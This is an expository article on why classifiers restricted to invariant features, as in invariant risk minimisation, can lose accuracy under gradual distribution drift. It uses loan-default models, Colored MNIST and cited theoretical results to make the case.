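# Why classifiers that use only invariant features can lose accuracy under distribution drift

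## Environments, features and drift

A classifier is a rule, learned from past examples, that assigns a label to a new case. A bank can train one on facts about past borrowers and the outcomes of their loans, then use it to predict which new applicants will default. This kind of training assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. That assumption fails over a decade of lending because incomes rise, occupations appear and decline, and the people who default differ from those who defaulted ten years earlier. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between training data and later data.

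One remedy is to restrict the classifier to features whose relation to the label has been the same in every observed setting. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known method of this kind, which searches for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training setting. The restriction protects against relations that break, but some of the discarded features still carry information about the label. When data change gradually, part of that information may still hold the following year, and a classifier that ignores it makes more mistakes than it needs to.

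### Environments and ordinary training

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, use loan default to illustrate the problem. A bank looks at an applicant's income, career and marital status, but social changes alter both the mix of applicants and what those facts imply about repayment. In a simplified version, the inputs x are income and occupation, and the label y is the outcome of the loan.

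An environment is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as a hospital, a region or, for the bank, a year. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, uses 1,347,681 real loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, of which 19.98% ended in default. The study uses the loans from before 2010 for initial training and treats each year from 2010 to 2018 as a separate test window.

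Two random halves of the same loan file follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which relations are stable. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers discard this information by routinely shuffling their data before splitting it into training and test sets.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the loans from all training years and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. ERM uses any feature that lowers this average, whether or not the feature meant the same thing in 2008 as in 2009. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions in an environment absent from the training data, such as 2015 for a model trained on loans from before 2010.

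Arjovsky and colleagues have a stricter aim, which is to minimize worst-case risk, the highest expected loss across a set of possible environments. Their set includes hypothetical environments, even one in which somebody switches off the Sun. Much of the disagreement over invariant features comes from this difference in aims. A bank that cares about next year's loans can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from an engineer who wants a guarantee against every conceivable change.

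### Kinds of shift

The usual taxonomy classifies drift by which part of the joint distribution has changed. The definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | More applicants are self-employed, but a self-employed applicant on a given income defaults as often as before |
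| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | Defaults double in a recession, but defaulters have the same mix of incomes and occupations as before |
| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | The same kinds of people apply, but clerks default more often than they used to |

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming covariate shift where the inputs cause the label. That sounds right for income and default, but it fails if the bank's records omit an important cause.

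The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Suppose that 20% of borrowers default, and that 60% of defaulters but only 30% of other borrowers have a low income. A low-income applicant then defaults with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. If a recession raises the overall default rate to 40% but leaves the income percentages in each group unchanged, that probability rises to 57%. This pure label shift has changed p(y | x), the distribution of the label given the inputs, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also lists p(y | x) as changing under label shift. The broad sense of concept shift, which is the useful one here, covers any change in p(y | x).

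Such changes are plausible in lending. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), a study of loans from 2015 to 2024, suggests that income or employment may carry a different weight in a strong economy than in a downturn. Lenders also revise how they judge a borrower's line of work. In *Headwind or tailwind?*, Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026) studied banks' estimates of default risk for private firms in four large euro-area economies. As public attention to AI rose after the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered their estimates for firms in highly AI-exposed industries by about 5%. These estimates do not establish that the true relation between industry and default risk changed, and they cover firms rather than individual borrowers.

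### Invariant, non-invariant and dynamic features

A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. Formally, the distribution of the label given the feature does not depend on the environment (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*). IRM requires only that the average label given the feature stay constant, but for a binary label the two conditions are equivalent because the average determines the whole distribution. The definition also applies to sets of features, and a feature can belong to an invariant set without being invariant by itself.

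A feature is non-invariant if its relation to the label differs between environments. A feature's link strength is how strongly, and in which direction, it is related to the label in an environment. For example, if construction workers default less often than other borrowers in a boom and more often in a slump, the link between construction work and default changes direction.

A dynamic feature is a non-invariant feature whose link strength changes in an ordered way over time, so that past strengths help predict the next one. For example, if the default rate of shop workers has risen slowly relative to everyone else's for eight years, a forecaster has some basis for predicting the relative rate in the ninth.

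### Invariant features and causes

Many writers treat "invariant" and "causal" as near synonyms, and a theorem supports this usage. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause X1 has variance σ², the label Y is X1 plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on the cause gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on the effect gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, so the effect is non-invariant, even though the equation that produces X2 from Y is the same in both.

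Arjovsky and colleagues then consider the environments produced by every intervention that preserves the average label given its direct causes and keeps the label's noise within a finite range. A predictor is invariant across all of these environments if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the label.

That result concerns all possible interventions, but no bank or hospital encounters every one. Over a smaller set of environments, an effect of the label can also be invariant. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer classifier and two patient populations with different skin tones. Skin tone changes how one symptom appears. If another symptom appears the same way in both populations, the causes of the disease and that symptom together form an invariant set, which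 can predict better than the causes alone.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) gives the general form of the idea, a "stable blanket" of predictors that contains the direct causes and may contain some effects. Pfister, Williams and colleagues proved that predicting from this set gives the lowest squared error of any set that still generalises to new environments.

The converse fails too: an observed cause need not be invariant. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show why. Let C be the observed causes of the label and U the unobserved ones. In environment e,

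P_e(y | C) = ∫ P(y | C, U) P_e(U | C) dU.

The first factor in the integral is the causal mechanism, which stays fixed. The second is the distribution of the hidden causes among people with the same observed causes, which can differ between environments. Suppose the bank sees income but not savings, and that low-income borrowers default 10% of the time if they have savings and 40% if they have none. If half of them have savings in one year, their default rate is 25%. If only a fifth do in another year, it is 34%. The relation the bank can measure between income and default has changed, even though income affects default in the same way in both years.

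The mechanism may also change, as it might after a reform of bankruptcy law. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) accounts for such changes by adding to its causal model a factor that varies over time and alters how the causes produce the label.

### Non-invariant features and useless ones

A feature is useless if it is independent of the label. If the default rate is the same every year, a useless feature such as shoe size is invariant, because the probability of default given shoe size is the overall default rate. So when the default rate is constant, any feature that is not invariant must carry information about the label in at least one environment. Invariance also does not guarantee usefulness. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a regression on no features is invariant and predicts poorly.

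The confusion comes partly from the word "spurious", which much of the literature applies to all non-invariant features. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, use it for a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Such a feature is useless at test time, but one whose correlation with the label has weakened or reversed can still improve predictions if the new correlation is known. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word because, they argue, the correlation between a label and a feature it causes is not spurious.

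Even a feature that is spurious in the sense of Murali and colleagues does not always reduce test accuracy. They trained an image classifier on pairs of stacked pictures. The lower picture showed a coat or a dress and determined the label. The upper picture matched the label perfectly in training but was blank at test time. When the upper pictures were simple handwritten digits, test accuracy fell to 50.75%, no better than guessing. When they were photographs of aeroplanes and cars, which are harder to tell apart than the clothes, the classifier learned to rely on the clothes and scored 98.95%.

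### Drift and arbitrary shift

Drift is change along an order, usually time. A set of hospitals has no natural order, so knowing how a symptom relates to a disease in five of them gives no trend to extend to a sixth. For an example ordered by time, Xie and colleagues use American high-school portraits from the 1900s to the 2000s, divided into 34 periods, in which hairstyles and clothing change gradually. Evolving domain generalisation, as defined by He and colleagues, is the task of training on a time-ordered series of environments and predicting in the ones that come next, with no data from those later environments in training.

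*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, so the task requires some such structure. An order in time does not provide it by itself. For example, in one of the synthetic series that Xie and colleagues test on, the labels reverse abruptly partway through, and this change cannot be predicted from the earlier data.

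### A model with two features

A small model makes these distinctions exact. Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced it to analyse IRM, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to change over time. With one feature of each kind, it reads:

- y is +1 or −1, each with probability 1/2
- zc is drawn from N(y·μc, σc²)
- zt is drawn from N(y·μt, σt²)

N(m, s²) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². For the bank, let y = +1 be a repaid loan and y = −1 a default. Let zc be a score based on income and zt a score based on occupation. The values of μc and σc are the same in every environment, so zc is the invariant feature. The value of μt changes from year to year, so zt is non-invariant, and it is dynamic if μt depends on its past values.

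The two features are independent given y, so once we know whether a loan was repaid, the income score does not help predict the occupation score. Real incomes and occupations are not independent in this way, and the real default rate is not one half, but these simplifications keep the arithmetic short.

The arrows of cause and effect do not matter here. The model generates the features from the label, as if they were symptoms. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that one can equally well read zc as a cause, because the log-odds of the label are a linear function of it, just as in logistic regression. To see this, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves for y = +1 and y = −1:

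[(zc + μc)² − (zc − μc)²] / 2σc² = 2μc·zc / σc².

Now suppose μc = σc = 1, so that the log-odds of repayment are 2zc. An applicant with a score of 0.5 then has a 73% probability of repaying, and an applicant with a score of 2 has a 98% probability. The best rule based on zc alone predicts repayment whenever zc is above zero. Among repaid loans, zc is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so it is above zero with probability 0.841. By symmetry, the rule is also right for 84.1% of defaults. Its overall accuracy is therefore 84.1% in every environment, because the accuracy does not depend on μt or σt.

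This constancy depends on the share of defaults staying fixed. Rosenfeld and colleagues allow the probability of y = +1 to be any number η, which adds log(η/(1 − η)) to the log-odds, but they hold η constant across environments. If a recession changed η, the best cut-off for zc would move, and zc would no longer be invariant.

For the occupation score, the same algebra gives log-odds of 2μt·zt/σt². A high score indicates repayment when μt is positive and default when μt is negative, and the score is uninformative when μt is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues place no restriction on μt, so it may take any value in a new environment. Xie and colleagues instead let each year's μt depend on earlier values. Suppose a bank has estimated μt for every past year and must now choose a classifier for the next one. Using zc alone will give 84.1% accuracy. The bank does not yet know the new μt, so it must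 judge whether adding zt will raise or lower that accuracy.

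## Why invariant risk minimisation discards features whose link to the label changes

A bank that follows IRM leaves out the occupation score. The score's link to default has differed between past years, so the bank treats next year's link as unknown and accepts the 84.1% accuracy that the income score alone gives. This reasoning comes from research on how to identify causes.

### From finding causes to making predictions

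In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that the relation between an effect and its causes stays the same when outside conditions alter the causes. Statisticians took much longer to use the converse, inferring causes by looking for relations that stay the same. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this into a procedure called invariant causal prediction.

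The procedure takes data from several environments and a list of candidate features. For every subset of the features, it tests whether one regression fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. It returns only the features common to all the subsets that pass. The full set of direct causes passes as long as no environment interferes with the label directly. So, apart from errors in the statistical test, every feature the procedure returns is a direct cause.

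In one example, biologists deleted single genes from yeast. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the deletion experiments than in undisturbed yeast, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Once the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, is known, the two kinds of data no longer differ significantly, so the set containing that gene passes.

This procedure is deliberately cautious. If two environments have identical distributions, the empty set passes and the procedure returns no features. That suits a scientist who wants to avoid false claims about causes, but not a bank that needs a forecast. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) therefore changes the last step to choose, among the subsets that pass, the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. When the environments are identical, this method uses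 every feature.

Both methods search through subsets of named features. The number of subsets grows quickly, and thirty features already have more than a billion. The methods also need individual inputs to be meaningful features, which isn't true of some data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels in photographs. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one set of pictures and 90% in another set, taken in a different country. The background is the non-invariant feature and the animal's shape is the invariant one, but no subset of pixels corresponds to shape, so the classifier has to compute it from the whole image.

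### The IRM objective

IRM replaces the search over subsets with a search over functions of the input. The objective is:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(v ∘ Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e.

Here Φ is the representation, a function that turns an input such as an image into features. The classifier w turns those features into a prediction, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and the sum is over the training environments.

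IRM's optimisation problem has two levels. The inner level finds the best classifier for a fixed representation Φ in each environment separately. Φ satisfies the constraint only if one classifier is best in all environments. The outer level picks the representation with the lowest total loss among those that satisfy the constraint. Without the outer level, IRM could choose a representation that discards all information, which is invariant but useless.

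The two-feature loan model shows why a changing link violates the constraint. Let μc = σc = σt = 1, and suppose that μt, the link strength of the occupation score, was 1 in 2008 and 0.5 in 2009. If Φ passes on both scores, the correct log-odds of repayment are 2zc + 2zt in 2008 and 2zc + zt in 2009. No single classifier is best in both years. Blending the scores into one number a·zc + b·zt does not help, because the log-odds given that number are

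2(a + b·μt) / (a² + b²)

times the number itself, and this multiplier changes with μt unless b is zero. If Φ passes on only the income score, the log-odds are 2zc in both years and the constraint holds. The size of the change is irrelevant. A link strength that moved from 1 to 0.99 would also violate the constraint, even though the occupation score would be almost as useful in the second year as in the first.

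The exact problem is hard to solve, since each candidate Φ requires a separate optimisation in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ].

In this version, Φ outputs the prediction, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The symbol ∇_w denotes the slope of the loss as w changes. If the slope is zero in an environment, scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the loss there. If it is zero in every environment, the same scale is best in all of them, which is a limited check that one classifier suits them all. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalises nonzero slopes, and setting it to 0 reduces IRMv1 to ordinary training.

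### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a random 25% of the labels. A classifier that recognises every digit perfectly is therefore right 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

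Colour is thus a better guide than shape in both training environments, and a classifier that continues to use it in the same way at test time will usually be wrong. The results, published in 2019, were as follows:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape alone | 75% | 75% |

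A rule based on colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% at test, so the ERM network came close to that rule. IRM's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test. The greyscale model did better still, but its designers had to know in advance that colour was the problem. IRM relied only on the difference in how often colour matched the label in the two training environments, 80% in one and 90% in the other.

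Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* and found that IRM's results varied more between runs. Its average test accuracy was 62.75%, with a standard deviation of 9.59 points over ten runs, compared with 2.5 in the original. They also tried minimising the loss in whichever training environment was worst, which gave a test accuracy of only 15.24%. Colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in both training environments, so discarding colour does not help a method that considers only the size of the training losses.

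Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the task to a shape bit and a colour bit so that they could calculate the solutions exactly. Each bit is +1 or −1, as is the label, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The best prediction from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape bit in both training environments, while the best prediction from colour alone is 0.6 times the colour bit in one environment and 0.8 times in the other.

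In this version, a compromise rule that predicts 0.7 times the colour bit has a loss slope of 0.07 in the first environment and −0.07 in the second, so its squared slopes add up to 0.0098. The shape rule has a slope of zero in both, but the colour rule has the lower total loss, 0.51 compared with 0.75. IRMv1 therefore selects the shape rule over this colour rule only if λ exceeds about 24. The penalty has to be this heavy because colour's link to the label is similar in the two training environments.

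ERM uses both the shape and colour bits, and follows colour when they disagree. Kamath and colleagues calculate that when the colours reverse, ERM is wrong 90% of the time, with a loss of 0.985. The shape rule's loss stays at 0.375, and even predicting zero for every image gives a loss of only 0.5. IRMv1 finds the shape rule in this example, but Kamath and colleagues also describe similar cases in which it does not.

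Colour still predicts the label in the test images, and a classifier that reversed the link it learned in training could be right 90% of the time. Stable Feature Boosting, a later method, relearns the link between colour and label at test time. IRM has no data from the test environment, so it cannot be used to detect whether the link has reversed.

### The premises behind discarding

The case for leaving out colour, background or occupation rests on four premises:

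1. Invariant features exist, and a method can find them from the training environments.
2. The invariant features are sufficient, or what they miss is not worth the risk of using the others.
3. The test environment may be any that preserves the mechanism producing the label.
4. The goal is low worst-case risk.

The claim that invariant features exist can be tested only in part. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that data can show whether a relation was the same in all the training environments, but not whether it will hold in the next one. As for finding the features, Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models that if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, a representation that gives an invariant predictor in all of them also gives one in every other environment the model allows. The required number of environments grows with the number of inputs, though they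 used only two for Colored MNIST.

The argument is so strict because it allows any environment that leaves the label's causal mechanism unchanged. In the linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 causes the label and X2 is an effect of it, so one permitted intervention sets X2 to a million for every case. A regression that gives X2 even a small weight then makes very large errors, and a larger intervention increases them further. Only a rule that ignores X2 has a finite worst-case risk. For linear models in general, Bühlmann states that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over perturbations of any strength, provided that the perturbations neither act directly on the label nor change how its causes produce it.

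It is hard to imagine an equivalent for the bank, because no event will multiply every applicant's occupation score by a million. It is easier to accept a milder premise, that the bank may have no basis for predicting which way the link between occupation and default will move, or how far.

### The minimax theorem

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the main formal result in favour of discarding features whose link to the label changes. Let S be an invariant set of features, and let f_S be the rule that predicts the average label given S. Consider every joint distribution of features and label that has a density and in which the distribution of the label given S is the same as in training. Among all continuous prediction rules, f_S has the lowest worst-case squared error over these distributions.

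The proof starts with any rule f, which may use all the features, and any environment Q in the collection. From Q, we can construct a second environment P in which the features outside S have the same joint distribution as in Q but are independent of the label and of the features in S. The relation between S and the label is the same in both environments, so P also belongs to the collection.

In P the extra features are pure noise, so f cannot have a lower error there than f_S. The error of f_S is the same in P as in Q, because it depends only on S and the label. So whatever error f_S has in one environment, f has at least that error in another. The worst-case error of f is therefore at least as high as that of f_S.

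For the bank, a year with μt = 0 is an environment of this kind. Suppose the bank trained on years in which μt was 1 and gives the two scores equal weight. It will be right for 92.1% of loans if μt stays at 1. If μt falls to zero, the occupation score's link to the label disappears without reversing, so the score only adds noise. This is enough to reduce accuracy to 76.0%, below the 84.1% that the income score alone still gives.

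The theorem requires that the invariant relation hold at test time as well as in training, that the test environment be free to break every other relation, and that success be measured by worst-case risk. It takes the invariant set as given, so it does not guarantee that IRM or any other method will find that set. The second condition is essential. If the colours in the two-bit task were guaranteed to match the label between 80% and 90% of the time, the compromise colour rule would never have a loss above 0.325, which is lower than the shape rule's 0.375.

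Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also found conditions under which discarding features whose link to the label changes does at least as well on average, so the case for discarding them does not depend entirely on a worst-case goal. In their example, the invariant features cause the label, and one further feature equals the label times a number γ, plus noise. Each environment draws its own γ independently from a common distribution. If that distribution has a mean of zero, a regression on the invariant features has an average squared error in new environments no higher than that of a regression on all the features, fitted to the pooled data. If the mean is not zero, this is guaranteed only when γ varies enough around it. When γ stays close to a non-zero mean, the regression on all the features can have the lower error.

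This result fits a collection of unrelated hospitals better than a series of years, because independent draws of γ rule out dynamic features. The paper also tests its method on a dataset of schools, where it did no better or worse than pooling, and suggests that the schools may have differed too little for the choice of method to matter.

### Sufficiency is a separate assumption

The proof of the minimax theorem does not use sufficiency, the condition that the other features add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known. The theorem holds even though the permitted environments include some in which the discarded features would identify the label almost perfectly.

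Papers state this assumption in a weaker and a stronger form. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar minimax result assuming that the invariant features are sufficient in at least one possible environment, which plays the role of P in the proof above. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) describes a much stronger standard assumption, that the invariant features are sufficient in all environments.

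If the invariant features are sufficient in every environment, as the stronger version assumes, discarding the other features doesn't reduce accuracy, but most of the reason to use IRM also disappears. The distribution of the label given all the features then equals its distribution given the invariant ones, which is the same in every environment. Only the distribution of inputs can change, which is covariate shift. Ahuja and colleagues show that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same solution as the data grow and need similar amounts of data to get there. In their covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, neither method was clearly better. IRM did much better in the three versions where colour and label had a common cause, the label determined the colour, or both.

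So IRM has its clearest advantage where sufficiency fails in the training data. It fails in Colored MNIST, where using colour raises the best possible training accuracy from 75% to 85%. A defender of IRM can therefore justify leaving colour out only by the other half of the premise, that the extra information is not worth the risk.

Choraria and colleagues give an example in which the invariant feature is not sufficient in any environment. In a simplified form, the label is

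y = x1 + c·x2 + noise,

where x1, x2 and the noise are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and c is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both features cause the label and they matter equally, but only x1 has a constant link to it. IRM keeps x1 and discards x2.

That choice minimises the worst-case error. A rule that predicts x1 + b·x2 has an expected squared error of σ² + (c − b)²σ². If c can take either sign, the worst case is σ² + (1 + |b|)²σ², which is lowest when b is zero. The minimax rule therefore ignores x2 and has an error of 2σ² in every environment, although a rule that set b equal to c in each environment would have an error of only σ².

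This is because a rule that uses x2 with the wrong sign has an error of 5σ², so the possible loss is three times the possible gain. Using x2 at full weight still gives a lower average error than dropping it if the chance of a wrong sign is below one in four. Whether to discard x2 therefore depends on how well one can predict c, which the minimax argument does not include.

### When the link reverses

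The argument for discarding such features is strongest when a link that was reliable in training reverses, because an ordinarily trained classifier can then do worse than guessing. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, provide evidence from three text classification tasks: whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance. They added a shortcut to each task. This text feature predicted the label well in two training environments, though better in one than in the other, and misled the classifier at test time.

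The experiments used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the label determined which extra words were inserted into the text. In the second, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted words. In the third, the training texts were selected so that an existing feature and the label tended to agree. ERM and IRM trained the same simple classifier on top of a fixed language model, so only the training objective differed.

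IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with label-dependent words, ERM scored 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. ERM fell below chance in four of the nine combinations, though only narrowly on the four-topic news task, where it scored 24.4% and guessing gives 25%. On data where the shortcut still worked as it had in training, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

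Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession. They completely reversed this correlation in the test data. Average accuracy was 43.35% for ERM and 78.78% for IRM, and IRM was more accurate for every pair.

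The researchers imposed the reversal in these experiments, so the results show how much discarding a feature helps if its link to the label reverses, but not how often such links reverse. Gene deletion is closer to a natural test, because the experimenters do not choose what happens to the other genes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predicted the activity of one yeast gene from that of others after an experimenter had deleted one of the predictors. They examined 269 cases in which the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not appear to cause it. Their method, which looks for an invariant set of predictors, made fewer severe errors than a regression on all the pooled data. However, a deletion is a drastic intervention, and it resembles the sudden loss of a link more than a gradual change over several years.

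One further experiment by Grunenwald and colleagues shows how the verdict depends on the frequency of reversal. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones, and then tested the classifiers on reviews in which the name agreed with the sentiment and on reviews in which it did not:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM with a heavy penalty (λ = 100) |
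|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM was much less sensitive to the names but less accurate when they were absent or helpful. On these figures, if every review contained one of the names, IRM would be more accurate overall only if the name contradicted the sentiment in more than about 60% of reviews. A lighter penalty (λ = 10) gave a better compromise, with 74.5% accuracy on the whole test set, compared with 73.9% for ERM and 70.4% for the heavy penalty.

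## Failing to find the invariant features is a separate fault

An IRM model can score badly in a new environment for two unrelated reasons. Training may fail to isolate the invariant features, so the model still relies on other features or has lost some of the invariant ones (identification failure). Even when training does isolate them, the model lacks the information that the discarded features carried (information loss).

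In the loan model, if the occupation score's link holds next year, using the income score alone lowers the bank's accuracy by eight points. This information loss is a reason to keep the occupation score. If the link vanishes, an IRM model that never dropped the occupation score also does about eight points worse than it could, but this is an identification failure, which calls for a better way of dropping the score. Only information loss bears on whether non-invariant features are worth keeping.

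In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), Gu, Fang and colleagues also treat the difficulty of the search and the lost predictive power as separate drawbacks. In their version of the cow and camel task, the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in the other. A model that ignores the background does best if the match rate falls to zero, but it may lose accuracy wherever the rate stays above 50%, even if the search for invariant features is perfect.

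### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments IRM needs in their model, which the loan example simplifies. They assume that the features are normally distributed, that the observed data are a linear mixture of those features, and that each training environment provides unlimited data. If there are more environments than non-invariant features, then, barring coincidences, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint excludes the non-invariant features. Otherwise, some representation that uses non-invariant features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so IRM selects the wrong representation.

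Two years of data are enough for IRM to reject occupation in the loan model because it is the only non-invariant feature. They can be too few if the model also has a score based on region, with the same unit noise. For example, the link strengths of occupation and region could be 1 and 0.5 in 2008, and 0.5 and 1 in 2009. Both links change, but the sum of the two scores has mean 1.5y and variance 2 in both years. The log-odds of repayment given the sum are therefore 1.5 times the sum in both years, which gives IRM no basis for rejecting the sum. Income and the sum together give 92.8% accuracy in training, compared with 84.1% for income alone, but accuracy falls to 75.4% if both links vanish in 2010.

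The sum even predicts better than income alone, with 85.6% accuracy in both training years. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved the general result that a model using no invariant features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant model in training when there are too few environments and the non-invariant features predict well enough.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, and suggested that in those problems only a representation that extracts the causal relation can match across two environments. The number of environments needed also depends on the method. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) presents a different algorithm for which this number grows more slowly than the number of non-invariant features, though only for a linear model with "fairly special assumptions".

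For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a solution that appears invariant in training but is not. The non-invariant features in each training environment cluster around their means. The model uses only the invariant features inside a large ball around each cluster, and all the features outside the balls, exactly as ERM would. With 100 non-invariant features, one choice of radius leaves fewer than four training cases in a million outside the balls, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far from the training environments, almost every case falls outside the balls, and the model behaves like ERM. If the links between the non-invariant features and the label also reverse strongly enough, it can misclassify about 97% of cases.

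This proves that such a solution exists and scores almost perfectly on the objective, but not that training a network will arrive at it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Successive years of loan applications overlap heavily, so a bank has less reason to worry about this failure.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

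Because IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, it can accept rules that IRM would reject. Kamath and colleagues showed how much this can matter with a counterexample from their task with a shape bit and a colour bit. The shape bit gives the wrong label in 10% of cases in every environment. The colour bit is wrong in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each rule's prediction in the direction of the shape bit, and its squared-error loss.

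| Rule | Prediction if colour agrees with shape | Prediction if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM (shape only) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 in the limit of a heavy penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 rule depends on colour more than ERM does, yet its loss slope is zero in both training environments. When colour and shape agree, the rule predicts 0.96, which is too high because the best predictions are 0.95 and 0.93 in the two environments. Its prediction of 0.29 when they disagree is too low, since the best predictions are then 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling all the predictions down would reduce the first error and increase the second, and the two effects cancel.

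Adding more training environments with colour error rates below 28% does not change which rule IRMv1 chooses. For a fixed rule, the slope is a linear function of colour's error rate, so a rule with zero slope at two error rates has zero slope at all of them.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, traced the problem to the form of the constraint. For squared error, a zero slope means that the average product of the prediction and the label equals the average squared prediction. Both averages can change from one environment to the next and still match, so the constraint doesn't force anything to stay constant. Their smallest example is a linear regression with one invariant feature, one non-invariant feature and two environments. Four solutions satisfy the constraint, and one of the non-invariant solutions has a lower training loss than the invariant one. The example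 has more environments than non-invariant features, so the guarantee of Rosenfeld and colleagues does not hold for linear problems in general.

Kamath and colleagues' counterexample assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted representation. When they trained neural networks on the matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, rather than a higher one. The difference in the table also would not have shown up in accuracy, because all three rules choose the label that matches the shape and so are right 90% of the time in every environment.

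### Training environments that are too similar

A low IRMv1 penalty may mean only that the model fits the training data well. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared slope in each training environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how quickly the slope can change as w changes. The proof assumes that such a bound exists and that the loss is never negative. Intuitively, a smooth loss already close to zero cannot be falling steeply. If the training environments are similar, a large network can reach a low loss in all of them by using non-invariant features, and the penalty will be small too. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large enough λ may still separate solutions that use non-invariant features from those that don't.

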